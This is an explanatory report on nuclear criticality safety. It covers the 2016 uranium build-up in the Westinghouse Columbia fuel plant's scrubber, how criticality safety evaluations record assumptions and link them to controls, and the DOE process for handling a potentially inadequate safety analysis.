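Water probably explains the discrepancy. The 197 kg is the net weight of wet sludge and chunks, but for the final analysis the laboratory dried and mixed the material before sampling it, and found about 47.2% uranium. If 87.5 kg is 47.2% of the dry weight, the dry weight was about 185 kg, and the other 12 kg, or 6%, was water. NRC does not give this calculation, but it reconciles the figures. An early estimate of about 100 kg of uranium probably came from the gross weight, which includes the containers. Westinghouse's notice to NRC, reprinted by the French anti-nuclear network Sortir du nucléaire (2017), gives a gross weight of 210.4 kg and an average of 47.8% uranium, which works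 out to just over 100 kg.

Workers later took a separate 255.15 kg from the packing section, and this too is the weight of all the material, not just the uranium. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Confirmatory Action Letter Inspection Report No. 70-1151/2016-008* (2016) divides it into 184 kg from the body of the scrubber and about 71 kg from the packing. The material would need to be only about 8% uranium to exceed the 20.82 kg limit.

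### Could a yearly clean-out have worked?

After the June restart the scrubber ran for six weeks before workers cleaned the inlet again. They removed 23.88 kg of material that was 21.2% uranium, or just over 5 kg of uranium. If uranium kept arriving in the transition at 5 kg every six weeks:

Time to reach 29 kg = 29 ÷ 5 × 6 ≈ 35 weeks

Uranium after a year = 52 ÷ 6 × 5 ≈ 43 kg

At that rate, the transition would be over the limit for the last 17 weeks of each year, even if it were cleaned perfectly and on time. A yearly clean-out would be enough only if less than about 3.3 kg built up every six weeks.

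The calculation is based on a single measurement, and NRC considered the true rate indeterminate. The measurement covers only the inlet, where NRC's restart inspectors counted the elbow and transition together. There is no comparable figure for the packing.

The longer record doesn't establish the rate either. According to Westinghouse's notice, the last extensive clean-out was in 2009. Seven years at 43 kg a year would have left about 300 kg of uranium in the transition, not 87. If nothing had left the transition since 2009, the average would have been only about 12 kg a year, and a thorough yearly clean-out would have been enough. But operators had pressure-washed the scrubber in most of those years, which must have removed some uranium or pushed it further in. If the May 2015 wash left the transition clean, uranium then gathered at nearly twice the six-week rate. The plant's yearly clean-out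 clearly failed, and a perfect one would probably have failed too, though that depends on the six weeks being typical.

### Why it did not go critical

Westinghouse calculated that k-effective for the material as workers found it was about 0.89, and that it would have taken another 310 kg of uranium to reach the license limit of 0.98. NRC accepted that the material was subcritical where it lay but rejected this estimate of the margin. Westinghouse had modeled the deposit as ammonium uranyl fluoride, which is about 57% uranium, but the samples averaged 41%. It also assumed that 4.1% of the uranium was uranium-235, when the plant's nominal figure for 2016 was 4.39% and its license allowed 5%. NRC also found no sign that anyone had validated the computer model for this compound.

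NRC calculations showed that the scrubber held enough uranium to go critical. The uranium stayed subcritical because most of the material from the transition lay in a trough, a shape that lets many neutrons escape. Pressure-washing had probably put it there, "by luck and not by design". If someone had piled it into a mound, it could have gone critical.

Harrison and Smith also point to luck in the chemistry. Fluoride and ammonia from the different exhaust streams had reacted with uranium to form ammonium uranyl fluoride, which barely dissolves in water. The operators were trying to dissolve the deposit without knowing how much uranium it contained, and they credit its insolubility with preventing a critical configuration. That insolubility had also let the deposit grow, because the sprays could not wash it away and the monthly samples did not detect it.

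### Why the regulator missed it

The NRC can't examine every system in a fuel plant in detail. According to Harrison and Smith, its license reviewers assess the overall safety program and then choose some systems for closer study, following guidance that favors higher-risk ones. Inspectors, none of whom were based at Columbia, set priorities in a similar way. Both groups took the risk ratings from the plant's own safety analysis.

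Westinghouse had rated the scrubber low risk because of the same four assumptions that made its controls look adequate. As a result, NRC paid less attention to the scrubber, where it would have had reason to question those assumptions. Several inspectors told the review team that a detailed inspection would probably have found the problems. They had the benefit of hindsight, but the plant's own inspection forms did record the deposits.

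NRC had warned fuel plants about this kind of build-up in 1985. *Information Notice No. 85-31* reported that highly enriched uranium had collected in ventilation ducts and on the walls of a scrubber, partly where the air cooled or changed direction. Three decades later, most inspectors didn't know about NRC's database of past events at fuel plants, or didn't know how to open it. Those who knew how to open it said it covered only fairly recent events in the United States.

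NRC's *Report on Lessons Learned from Uranium Accumulation in Scrubber/Ventilation System* (2017) recommended that license reviewers examine the technical justification for calling an accident low risk, and that inspectors visit every system with potentially serious consequences within a set period, whatever its rated risk. The second recommendation is the stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the plant's assumptions about likelihood. A criticality in the scrubber would be just as dangerous however unlikely the plant believed it to be. In a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *Kudos to NRC for Lessons-Learned Review at Columbia Fuel Fabrication Facility*, Lochbaum (2017) praised the review and noted that the team still accepted the need to put most effort into high-risk systems.

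### The same assumptions elsewhere

NRC inspectors reviewed 11 other evaluations of ventilation systems at Columbia and found similar unvalidated assumptions in several, including low uranium content and few airborne particles. The scrubber that S-1030 had replaced in 2002 still held about 15 kg of residual material containing uranium, without any analysis or controls. Westinghouse eventually cleaned seven scrubbers and 2,200 feet of duct, according to *Review of S-1030 Scrubber Event*, a presentation by DeWitt (2016), one of its senior executives.

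*Some Recent Hold-up Issues at NRC-Licensed Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Rubenstone, 2019) describes a similar build-up at another company, BWX Technologies. In July 2017, nine months after NRC alerted fuel plants to the Columbia build-up, workers doing routine maintenance opened two vessels of drying agent and found them loaded with uranium. The vessels purified the air for gloveboxes where the company processed highly enriched uranium for research reactors. Uranium had been getting past the filters, and nobody had surveyed the vessels. The company's criticality staff calculated a k-effective below 0.92. NRC staff later attributed both events to improper analysis of credible plant conditions.

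### Were weak management and culture the real cause?

In its own investigation, Westinghouse instead identified two root causes: weak control of changes to the plant, and managers who didn't question the evaluation or the condition of the scrubber. It attributed both to long-standing weaknesses in the plant's safety culture. NRC's restart inspectors reached similar conclusions about the culture in a separate analysis.

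The plant removed the oven filters and stopped draining the spray water without considering how either change would affect the scrubber. Operators twice reported the fallen slab and were told to carry on. Audits were also weak; in 2014, auditors checked only that staff had copied the ventilation controls correctly from the evaluation into the plant's safety analysis and procedures. An earlier build-up in the plant's incinerator, in 2004, had also involved more uranium than expected, and the corrective actions had not been effective.

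Poor control of changes can't be the whole explanation, however. The assumption of minor accumulation was already false when Westinghouse adopted it in June 2009, and the plant's own records of the clean-outs in 2006 and May 2009 showed this. Harrison and Smith write that the assumptions became invalid over time as the process changed, but that doesn't describe this one, even if removing the filters in 2005 caused the build-up.

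A better safety culture would almost certainly have exposed the false assumptions sooner, perhaps in December 2009 and surely by May 2016. Until then, a yearly visual inspection would still have been inadequate, because at the six-week rate even a careful, well-trained crew would have exceeded the limit on the same schedule. "Safety culture" is also broad enough to explain almost any accident in hindsight, whereas the plant could have tested the assumption by weighing and analyzing what came out of the scrubber each year. Poor safety culture is most convincing as an explanation of why nobody did that for seven years.

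### New controls and enforcement

The plant first responded by cleaning the transition more often, which NRC's inspectors criticized as cleaning out the scrubber instead of making the safety controls work. Before the October 2016 restart, the plant also fitted new filters to the ovens, put the packing in removable baskets, resumed draining off used spray water and installed a new inlet transition. Workers had to inspect the transition every week and clean the packing every six weeks, measuring the uranium each time, with criticality staff overseeing both jobs. NRC's inspectors checked that the revised evaluation contained no unvalidated assumptions.

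In a settlement with NRC, set out in *Westinghouse Electric Company, LLC* (NRC, 2017), the company acknowledged four violations: failing to make a criticality highly unlikely, to assure that the process would stay subcritical, to keep its controls reliable, and to report within an hour that none of them was working. NRC imposed no fine and issued no formal notice of violation. In return, Westinghouse agreed to open and clean the scrubber every quarter, monitor it for early signs of build-up, and create a database linking the criticality controls to the documents that implement them. Westinghouse (2020) reported that it had validated the whole database and that a new survey showed an improved safety culture. In *Westinghouse Electric Company*, Dudes (2020) informed the plant that NRC had confirmed that the company had met its commitments.

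The database should help prevent another omission like that of the annual mass measurement, which was in the evaluation but not consistently in the procedures. It won't reveal a wrong prediction, and one of the new controls still relies on a prediction. Westinghouse credits the oven filters with catching at least 95% of the uranium dust by mass, based on the manufacturer's data and an estimate of particle sizes. In 2009 the plant redesigned the oven hoods using a document that underestimated the size of the particles the air would carry. If the new estimate is also wrong, the weekly inspections and quarterly clean-outs should reveal the error within months. Even at the 2016 rate, about 11 kg of uranium would reach the inlet in a quarter, well below the 29 kg limit.

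## How criticality safety evaluations record assumptions and link them to controls

A criticality safety evaluation at a DOE site has a section for assumptions. Listing assumptions there makes them easier to notice and question than placing them among the process descriptions, as Westinghouse did at Columbia.

The format comes from DOE-STD-3007, the Department of Energy (DOE) standard for writing these evaluations. Under DOE's 2026 order on facility safety, sites must follow the 2017 edition or another documented method that DOE has approved. According to DOE's undated notice *Reaffirmation of DOE-STD-3007-2017*, a review of that edition found nothing essential to update. The writer's guide for the Uranium Processing Facility, a new plant at the Y-12 site, follows the 2017 edition and adds much more detail. The guide's main headings nearly match those that McKamy and Reynolds (2007) set out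 for the previous edition in *Guidelines for Preparing Criticality Safety Evaluations*.

### The steps of an evaluation

The analyst first describes the process in enough detail for a reviewer who knows the plant to judge the analysis independently. McKamy and Reynolds want any assumptions about the process stated and justified here. Bartholomay adds a table of boundaries, because neighboring operations have separate evaluations and a hazard can be left out of both. In the guide's example, one evaluation covers a glovebox where a machine makes lumps of fissile material, and another covers the cart that takes the lumps away. The cart also passes the glovebox every day carrying material from other processes. In the table, the glovebox wall is the boundary, and the cart's evaluation must cover what happens when material on the cart comes close to material in the glovebox.

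Next the analyst explains how the limits will be set, whether from a published standard, a handbook, an experiment or a validated calculation. An analyst who uses a computer program must name the cross-section library it draws on. Engineers can then find the evaluations that used that library if it later turns out to be faulty, as the one supplied with KENO did.

The analyst then estimates the range of normal conditions, including ordinary variation, and shows that the process stays subcritical throughout. Bartholomay requires this step even when the abnormal conditions are worse. The analyst must explain why any assumption made here is valid and document any control's dependence on it.

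Evaluators then identify the contingencies, the unlikely changes that the process must withstand. McKamy and Reynolds recommend a disciplined method, such as fault trees or structured "what if" questions, with help from operators and process specialists. Where practical, the plant should change the process so that a contingency cannot happen.

Bartholomay tells analysts to name each contingency after the physical quantity that changes. For example, the analyst should write "overflow of concentrated uranium solution onto the floor" instead of "plugged drain hole", because a plugged drain does not affect k-effective until liquid collects. The analyst must also describe how large the change is and why it is unlikely. The analyst should not call a change unlikely if one operator could cause all of it with a single mistake.

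For each contingency, the analyst lists everything the argument relies on in five groups: controls in this evaluation, controls in other evaluations, plant programs and procedures, the nature of the operation, and assumptions. A later section of the evaluation collects all the controls and assumptions.

The 2007 edition required analysts to list every control but only recommended that they list the important assumptions. The staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board read the 2017 edition as requiring analysts to document assumptions. The staff reviewed a sample of evaluations from three sites and found that some could have documented assumptions better, but considered this a minor concern.

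### What an assumption entry contains

Bartholomay defines an assumption as "a property or characteristic that is accepted as being valid" and that the evaluation may not directly control. Each entry has three parts:

- **Description:** a clear and concise statement of the assumption.
- **Justification:** why the assumption is conservative and why it suits this evaluation.
- **Recommended confirmation method:** the calculation, datasheet or other document that will verify it. If the analyst thinks none is necessary, the entry can simply read "No confirmation required".

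The project must confirm its assumptions, and document that it has done so, before an evaluation takes effect.

The guide includes standard entries for analysts to adapt, some easier to disprove than others. One assumes that the plant's sprinklers, if they all went off, would put less than 0.01 grams of water in each cubic centimeter of air. A calculation gave 0.0067, but it was not final when the guide came out. The confirmation method is to issue the final calculation with a result below 0.01. This entry is good because it gives a numerical limit and a test that could show the assumption is wrong.

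A second entry assumes that broken uranium metal fills between 20% and 75% of the space it occupies. The lower figure matters because looser packing can raise k-effective when there is water between the pieces. Most of the measurements in the justification are well above 20%, but one batch of sheared scrap came out at 15%. Bartholomay accepts that a limited amount of metal may pack this loosely, still considers 20% conservative, and asks for no confirmation. That may well be right for the plant as a whole, but it depends on the loose scrap staying limited, and the entry doesn't assign anyone to check that.

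A third entry resembles Westinghouse's belief about its scrubber. It assumes that uranium builds up in ventilation ducts slowly enough for regular surveys to reveal the trend before any limit is at risk, and that no credible upset would bring in a large amount at once. The justification is that little dust becomes airborne and that filters and mist eliminators catch most of it. The entry again requires no confirmation.

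Unlike the monthly liquid samples at Columbia, which missed solid deposits, the surveys can detect them because they measure radiation from uranium inside the duct. If the assumption is wrong, frequent enough surveys should show it. Bartholomay also rules out this method where an unacceptable amount could gather within a few months, in which case the plant has to track the uranium run by run. At the rate measured in 2016, the Columbia transition would have taken about eight months to reach its limit, so surveys every month or two would probably have caught the build-up.

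The entry still relies on the filters. Unless the evaluation also lists them as controls, someone could remove one for a production reason, as Westinghouse did with its oven filters in 2005, and make the assumption false without breaking any rule.

### An illustrative entry

The following invented entry uses the guide's format. It covers the glovebox with the 350-gram limit, where the engineer assumed that no uranium was left over from earlier work. A complete absence is hard to verify, so the entry allows a small amount.

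For example, an evaluation might record the assumption that no more than 20 grams of uranium-235 remains in a glovebox between jobs. The justification could be that the largest credible mistake is a double batch of 700 grams, which with 20 grams of residue makes 720 grams, or 90% of the 800-gram critical mass. This analysis is conservative because it adds all the residue to the batch, although in practice the residue lies in thin deposits on the floor and in the corners. The justification would also record that operators wipe down the glovebox after each job and that the largest residue found in 12 earlier surveys was 8 grams. As the confirmation method, the evaluation could recommend a radiation survey of the empty glovebox, before the evaluation takes effect, that finds less than 20 grams of uranium-235 after allowing for measurement error.

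The entry shows how the limit would change if the assumption were wrong. If the survey found 30 grams, the limit would have to fall to (720 − 30) ÷ 2 = 345 grams per container.

It also has weaknesses that a reviewer could easily miss. The survey happens once, but residue can build up for years afterwards. An analyst who expects build-up should make the 20 grams a control, checked by a survey every few months. The justification also relies on operators wiping down the glovebox, which they will do reliably only if a procedure requires it.

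The 20 grams may not all be available either. A scale that reads 3% low would let operators put about 721 grams into a double batch, which uses up the whole allowance before anyone counts the residue. An analyst could write one entry for the scale and another for the residue, each acceptable by itself, and exceed the 90% ceiling when both errors occur together. (The glovebox would still be subcritical, since the ceiling is well below the critical mass.)

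The entry doesn't name the control that depends on it. Bartholomay requires analysts to document such dependence, but the three-part format has no separate line for it. Another example in the guide shows how to do it. An entry on ductwork records the assumption that water can leak in at no more than about 10 gallons per minute, and cites the control that keeps the ductwork sound. The suggested wording for that control names the assumption that relies on it. An engineer who wants to relax the control will see from either entry that a calculation depends on it.

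### Assumptions and controls from other documents

Evaluations rely heavily on calculations that engineers publish as separate reports. Bartholomay requires the analyst to list the relevant assumptions from those reports as well as any new ones. In some cases the analyst can cite an assumption in a calculation without repeating its justification and confirmation method, so the reader needs a second document to find them. The guide limits this problem by banning "daisy chained" references, in which one document cites another that cites a third. It also does not accept private communications or preliminary calculations as references.

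One evaluation can also rely on a control from another. For example, the plant controls the shape of uranium "buttons" where it makes them, and the evaluation for the storage area relies on that shape. The people who make the buttons could have a good production reason to change the shape without having any cause to think about storage.

The guide has two safeguards against this. The written basis for the control must state that the control protects another process. Each evaluation must also list in its references every other evaluation it relies on. A database of these references lets an analyst who revises one evaluation find others that the change might affect. A table in the borrowing evaluation gives each borrowed control's number and wording, although the wording only has to capture the control's intent. If the other evaluation doesn't exist yet, the analyst writes an assumption describing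 the control it will contain, and that control is only planned until the evaluation is issued.

Analysts can also rely on plant-wide programs, such as the nuclear material accounting program, which keeps the scales calibrated. Bartholomay tells analysts to check that a program imposes the requirement they need before citing the program.

These evaluations rely heavily on plant programs. Analysts usually judge it "not credible" that a safety feature could fail because somebody bought or installed the wrong part, though they may choose to evaluate such a failure. To support this judgment, the guide supplies a standard paragraph that credits the engineering, quality, maintenance and configuration management programs. If these programs work well, a buyer will not replace a 5-inch vessel with a 6-inch one. But the same paragraph can appear in every evaluation at the plant, so a weakness in purchasing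 could undermine many of them at once.

### Hidden administrative controls

Some equipment protects people only if someone takes a particular action. A watertight container keeps water away from uranium only while its lid is closed, so an evaluation that lists the container as a passive control also relies on a worker to close it. Bartholomay tells analysts to search the engineered controls for such hidden administrative controls and to list every administrative control the equipment needs. Analysts must also look for engineered features that could practicably replace the administrative controls.

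A rule can also permit more than the analyst intended. Suppose a limit of 20 kilograms of uranium powder covers a workstation, a scale and a portable table. If operators apply the limit to each place separately, they can have 60 kilograms in all. Under the guide, analysts write one requirement with the word "total" if the limit applies to the sum, and a separate requirement for each place if it does not. Notes that explain a control must not contain requirements.

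At the Uranium Processing Facility, software will carry out parts of some administrative controls, such as moving motorized carts or lining up valves, so the written procedures alone will not contain all of these controls. The guide lists 16 evaluations that this may affect and treats the software as "an extension of the operator".

### Credit for the nature of the process

Analysts can also rely on facts about the process that no criticality rule controls. Bartholomay defines the "nature of the process" as known ways of operating, the actual form of the fissile material, and behavior predictable from the laws of nature. For example, an analyst may treat uranium as spread evenly through an air filter because of how such filters catch particles. The broader term "nature of the operation" also includes equipment and procedures that the plant would use for production anyway.

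Ignoring such facts would be strange, and turning each of them into a rule would create the infraction traps described earlier. However, production staff can change these conditions. Suppose a furnace takes only one crucible at a time because that makes better castings. Production staff would see a new furnace that takes two as an improvement, and no criticality limit on the old one would prevent the change.

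Bartholomay requires the analyst to ensure that the facts an evaluation relies on will remain true. Any restriction needed for criticality safety must become a requirement or part of a criticality-related program. The nature of the operation can help show that an event is unlikely, but it can't be the only basis for judging an abnormal condition safe.

US regulators have objected to a looser version of this practice. NRC's *NMSS-0021. Unlikely Events* describes inspections at the gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium. The plants were counting an "unlikely event" as one of the two contingencies that double contingency requires, without any specific control to make the event unlikely. NRC accepted this for external events such as earthquakes and floods. It argued that most other events are unlikely only because of particular equipment or practices. If nobody identifies these as important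 to safety, the plant can't protect them from changes or ensure that they stay reliable.

The case involved a bank of evaporators at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio. The plant had classed their failure as unlikely even though they had a history of failing. The plant's operator consulted the national standards body, which agreed with the NRC. The NRC considered the issue isolated and of low safety significance, and dropped it in 2001 while preparing a letter to clarify the rule. It also expected new regulations for fuel plants to make such problems less likely.

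NRC's objection seems right, and at Portsmouth the maintenance history alone contradicted the claim. The Department of Energy's checklist for sites to assess their own criticality programs, DOE-STD-1158 (2002), has assessors check whether the contingencies are at least unlikely and whether they take account of earlier upsets and broken limits. That check would have caught the problem at Portsmouth.

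### Tracing controls to the plant floor and back

Once an evaluation is complete, the site has to link its controls to the people and equipment that carry them out. At Y-12, the contractor keeps a crosswalk for each evaluation, which lists how the plant carries out each control. Savannah River, a DOE site in South Carolina, has a database that links controls to operating procedures and periodic checks. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff considered both best practices. They also noted that sites have few requirements to maintain such links after the first check that a control is in place.

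An illustrative crosswalk for the 350-gram glovebox might look like this. The last column adds to the links that the Board's staff described.

| Control in the evaluation | Where the plant carries it out | What the control assumes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 350 grams of uranium-235 in a container | Sign on the glovebox; weighing step in the procedure | The scale is accurate, and no more than 20 grams of residue is present |
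| One container in the glovebox at a time | Sign on the glovebox; pre-job briefing | Containers outside the glovebox are too far away to matter |
| Daily check of the scale | First step of the procedure | The test weight is accurate |

Reading from left to right, from the evaluation to the floor, reveals controls that were never put into practice, like the yearly measurement of uranium mass at Columbia. Reading in the other direction reveals outdated signs and rules. If an analyst has lowered a limit to 345 grams but the sign still says 350, someone who starts from the sign will find the mismatch. They may also find a rule that no current evaluation supports.

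DOE-STD-1158 covers this backward check. Under the 2002 edition, assessors ask whether annual reviews verify the "vertical traceability of controls from floor level documents back to the parent CSE" (criticality safety evaluation) and whether this traceability is up to date. The Board's staff found sites still using the 2010 edition, which DOE has archived. The staff preferred a newer guide by the department's Criticality Safety Support Group.

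The annual reviews are also the main routine chance to check assumptions. The national standard on administrative practices, ANSI/ANS-8.19, requires plants to review operations at least once a year. Reviewers must verify that people are following the procedures and that process conditions have not changed in a way that affects the evaluation. The second check is much harder because reviewers have to know which conditions the evaluation relies on.

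Some of the reviews the Board's staff observed lasted 15 minutes, and others lasted more than an hour. Fifteen minutes is enough to ask operators about their limits, but probably too short to compare a process with a long evaluation. The staff thought the reviews were too much like oral exams for the operators, when reviewers could have used them to learn from the operators. Y-12 requires reviewers to watch the work being done, which the staff considered a best practice.

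A review may cover only some of the activities in an evaluation. The Board's staff found problems that had lasted several years in activities nobody had picked for review, and suggested recording which activities each review covers. Some sites also review the evaluations themselves on a schedule. Savannah River does this every three years, and Y-12 has started a five-year cycle.

### Turnover and inherited evaluations

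These observations come from a staff report dated November 18, 2024, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sent to the Secretary of Energy on March 17, 2025. The staff chose Y-12, Savannah River and Los Alamos because these sites have the department's largest and most active criticality safety programs. They interviewed workers, watched operations and sampled 32 evaluations: 10 from Y-12, 13 from Los Alamos and 9 from Savannah River. They found no imminent hazards and noted that evaluations written under the 2017 edition of DOE-STD-3007 were better than those under the 2007 edition.

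Most controls in the sample were passive or administrative, and the staff described the reliance on administrative controls as heavy. The Board had made the same observation in TECH-29, a February 2001 technical report that also called for more time on the process floor. The staff repeated that call in 2024. TECH-29 also recommended formal programs to maintain passive safety features, and Y-12 now evaluates all its passive controls to decide which need inspections for wear.

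The staff's largest concern was turnover. The table gives the share of workers with more than five years in their current role.

| Site and area | Fissile material handlers | Their supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, Technical Area 55 | 11% | 9% |
| Savannah River, L-Area | 24% | 0% |
| Y-12, enriched uranium operations | 45% | 8% |

These figures start from the date each person qualified for the role, so they leave out earlier experience. Some of the supervisors had long careers in nuclear operations, and others had very little background in it.

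Criticality engineers, who write and maintain the evaluations, were also leaving. Y-12 lost 26 of them in about two and a half years and hired 41. In April 2024 it had 33 qualified engineers, of whom 14 had less than five years of experience and 11 had more than 20. About 20 more were still in training. If the trainees were all new to the work, roughly two-thirds of the combined group had less than five years of experience. At Los Alamos, the number of qualified engineers, not counting subcontractors, fell from 19 to 11 by the end of 2022.

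Part of an evaluation's basis may exist only in its author's memory and be lost when the author leaves. The Board's staff found several cases in which the current engineers or criticality safety officers could not explain the basis of an evaluation because its authors had left the site. The contractors eventually showed that none of these cases involved a safety problem, and agreed to make future revisions clearer. The staff don't report the number of cases, but even a few are a reason to doubt that the documents are as clear to newcomers as Bartholomay wants.

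Turnover can also weaken an assumption directly. Bartholomay lets analysts assume that the conduct of operations program, which covers training and discipline on the plant floor, provides skilled operators and "operating procedures that can be followed without error". An evaluation that relies on this assumption lists it as a program, so the assumption needs no separate justification or confirmation method. The Board's staff believe that a less experienced workforce can still operate safely but may need more detailed requirements and guidance. An analyst who wrote an evaluation for an experienced crew may not have included them.

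### Assumptions the analyst does not notice

The format works only for assumptions that the analyst recognizes as assumptions. If an analyst takes for granted that uranium dissolves in a scrubber, that assumption is never recorded, justified or confirmed, and the crosswalk still looks complete.

Parts of the format make such gaps more likely. Under Bartholomay's guide, analysts don't have to document an upset they consider not credible, although they should generally explain that judgment if the event seems plausible. They can also treat a feature as part of normal conditions when its purpose is obvious. For example, if a water pipe has an air gap that stops uranium solution from flowing back into it, they don't have to evaluate backflow as an abnormal condition, though they must still list the air gap as a control if they rely on it. When a scenario is missing, a later reader may therefore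 be unable to tell whether the analyst considered and rejected it or never thought of it.

The people who would notice a missing assumption may also have been absent when the team looked for hazards. The Board's staff point out that many current operators joined after the controls were chosen. The staff suggest using the annual reviews to go through the hazards and the reasons for each control with operators in their work areas. An operator who learns that a limit assumes a clean glovebox can then report when it isn't clean.

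Y-12 also has a formal way to raise doubts about an evaluation when nobody has broken a rule. Its managers created a category for potential criticality safety issues, such as a suspicion that an analysis doesn't cover the worst case. Staff have used it to record and resolve several potential issues they found by rereading existing evaluations.

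## What nuclear operators must do when a safety analysis proves wrong

The contractor that runs a DOE nuclear facility must act when the facility's safety analysis might be wrong, without waiting for confirmation. Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 830.203, this situation is a "potential inadequacy of the safety analysis". The regulation sets out four steps but no deadlines, and contractors have differed widely over how soon to begin them.

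### The four required steps

The contractor must:

1. put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one;
2. notify DOE;
3. determine whether the problem is an "unreviewed safety question", and tell DOE the result;
4. send DOE an evaluation of the safety of the situation before lifting any restrictions.

DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) adds time limits. The guide is not mandatory, but each contractor must write its own procedure, get DOE's approval for it and follow it.

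| Stage | Recommended limit |
|---|---|
| Investigate new information and decide whether to declare a potential inadequacy | 7 calendar days |
| Make the facility safe | Immediately after declaring |
| Determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question | 7 calendar days after declaring |
| Submit the safety evaluation, if there is one | 30 calendar days |
| Keep operating under a temporary approval | 12 months |

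A contractor might make the facility safe by stopping work in one area, or by posting a fire watch if a sprinkler system is in doubt. The contractor chooses these restrictions without waiting for DOE's approval, though DOE can order others.

The third step uses a test that DOE designed for planned changes. Before changing a facility, a contractor asks whether the change could make an analyzed accident or equipment malfunction more likely or more harmful, or make a new type of accident or malfunction possible. If so, the change involves an unreviewed safety question and DOE must approve it. After a discovery, the contractor asks the same question about the condition it found, as if that condition were a proposed change.

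The answers are easy to misread because they concern who has the authority to approve. "Yes" means that DOE has to approve the solution, though the facility may still be safe. The analysis may have been wrong even if the answer is "no," which means that the contractor could have approved the condition by itself.

If the answer is yes and the contractor can't resolve the problem within about a month, it can ask DOE for a "justification for continued operation", a temporary approval with its own hazard analysis, extra controls and a defined end. A contractor may not use one to get approval for new work.

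### Plant differences, analytical errors and new methods

A potential inadequacy in a safety analysis can arise because the plant differs from what the analysis describes. In DOE's example, the analysis describes three pumps but the facility has two. The analysis can also contain an error, such as a wrong input, an unsuitable model or an invalid assumption. Both problems start the same process. A broken part does not start it if the analysis already allowed for that failure, but if the part failed for a reason outside the analysis's assumptions, the contractor should declare a potential inadequacy.

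A safety analysis can become wrong when something outside the plant changes, even if the plant and the document do not. Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, has a safety analysis for moving radioactive material by road, which assumes certain distances between the shipments and the public. DOE changed those distances when it gave some unused land to local governments, but nobody revised the analysis. DNFSB's *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending January 24, 2025* (2025) describes shipments that then passed within 10 meters of the site boundary. The contractor declared a potential inadequacy, found an unreviewed safety question, and banned most shipments in the affected area that did not meet the federal rules for public roads.

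The process applies when a new analytical method suggests that the existing analysis might understate a hazard. Adopting a new method does not start the process by itself. If it did, contractors would have a reason to avoid better methods. In the KENO case, switching to a better data library would have been a new method, and the 3% error it revealed would have been new information.

This distinction can be awkward to apply to earthquake studies. DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) explains that deciding to update a site's earthquake study is not a potential inadequacy. If the update shows a hazard that the safety analysis might not cover, the contractor must start the process, even if the study is unfinished. Determining whether buildings and equipment could withstand the stronger shaking can take far longer than seven days, so DOE may allow more time. DOE also considers restrictions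 often unnecessary until engineers find something that could fail. That is reasonable for a rare earthquake, but it means the facility keeps operating before anyone knows whether the analysis still holds.

### How long new information can wait

DNFSB's *Complex-Wide Implementation of the Potential Inadequacy of the Safety Analysis Process* (2020) examined how long contractors took to decide whether new information was a potential inadequacy. DOE's guide at the time allowed "hours to days but not weeks". The limit was three business days at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. It was ten at Y-12 and at Pantex, a Texas plant that handles complete nuclear weapons. Pantex had the longer limit even though its worst accidents could expose the public to far more radiation than those at the repository.

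The staff also collected records of actual cases, mostly from 2016 to 2019.

| Site | Times new information entered the process | Average days to a decision | Longest case | Potential inadequacies declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 80 | 13.9 | 44 days | 20 |
| Pantex | 98, of which 54 went on to the second stage | 7.4 for those 54 | 60 days | 54 |
| Y-12 | 50 | 9.0 | 109 days | 15 |

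At Los Alamos, 80 cases over 1,081 days took an average of 13.9 days each to investigate, or about 1,110 days in total. The laboratory therefore had, on average, one unresolved doubt about a safety analysis at any time.

These figures leave out any time before the formal process began. On June 11, 2018, the Board's staff questioned the numbers Los Alamos used to convert an intake of heat-source plutonium, a highly radioactive form used in power supplies, into a radiation dose. The laboratory held several internal meetings and entered its formal process 37 days later. It declared a potential inadequacy and restricted operations on day 65. The staff called the period before the formal process an informal "pre-new-information" phase and considered it contrary to the regulation.

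Savannah River's average was much shorter, at 2.6 days, but the site started counting only when someone signed a form. It recorded one case as taking zero days, although staff had discovered the problem about nine days earlier. Pantex generally waited for a formal notice from the laboratories that design the weapons, even if its own staff already knew of the concern.

The 2022 guide later added the seven-day limits. They would have shortened the Los Alamos case, but perhaps only its last 28 days. Contractors may still check whether information is valid before starting the process, and they need not start it while the information is "unconfirmed or unverified". But DOE expects them to start as soon as there is a credible reason for doubt. Someone has to decide when a doubt becomes credible, and that person may also be responsible for keeping the facility running.

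Delays have continued in at least one place. DNFSB's *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending July 4, 2025* (2025) describes concerns among the Board's inspectors and DOE's local staff about how long the contractor for Hanford's waste tanks took to evaluate potential inadequacies and put temporary protections in place. The contractor had found that parts of its process did not comply with DOE's requirements or guidance, and was revising its procedures.

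### Searching for hidden assumptions before an event

The process starts only when somebody notices a problem. A "legacy review" looks for problems in an old analysis before anything happens. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of DOE contractors, provides a template in *Best Practices in Performing DSA Legacy Reviews* (Best Practice 176).

The team begins by finding every calculation that the safety analysis cites and collecting the originals in one place. Old calculations can be hard to find because they may not be obvious from the citations or the records. The reviewers then decide which calculations the analysis still depends on.

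Reviewers recompute all relevant calculations by the contractor's own safety analysts. For selected work by others, such as structural or plane-crash calculations, they check the reasoning and whether the conclusions match the safety analysis. In both cases, they check that the software is on the approved list and look for key assumptions missing from the safety analysis or its operating limits. This last check matters most for finding unstated assumptions, because recomputing would not reveal them.

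A broad review of one facility takes about six specialists and three months. A narrower one, limited to topics where earlier reviews found problems, takes about four specialists and one or two months. If everyone worked full time, that would be 18 person-months for the broad review and four to eight for the narrow one. This seems a reasonable amount of work for an analysis that may govern a facility for decades, although EFCOG describes the benefits only in general terms and gives no figures for errors found.

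The template has two weaknesses. The team comes largely from the division that writes the safety analyses, so its members may share the assumptions they are looking for. The template also suggests that criticality safety evaluations probably don't need review, because criticality specialists already review them. At Columbia, such a review missed the false assumptions about the scrubber.

The reviewers classify their findings as "routine", which can wait for the next annual update, or "priority", which the contractor should fix as soon as practicable. DOE wants larger projects that reconstruct a facility's lost or outdated design records to have a way to quickly identify any question that might be a potential inadequacy. Legacy reviews need this too, because otherwise a team could find a serious error in its first week and leave it in a draft report for three months.

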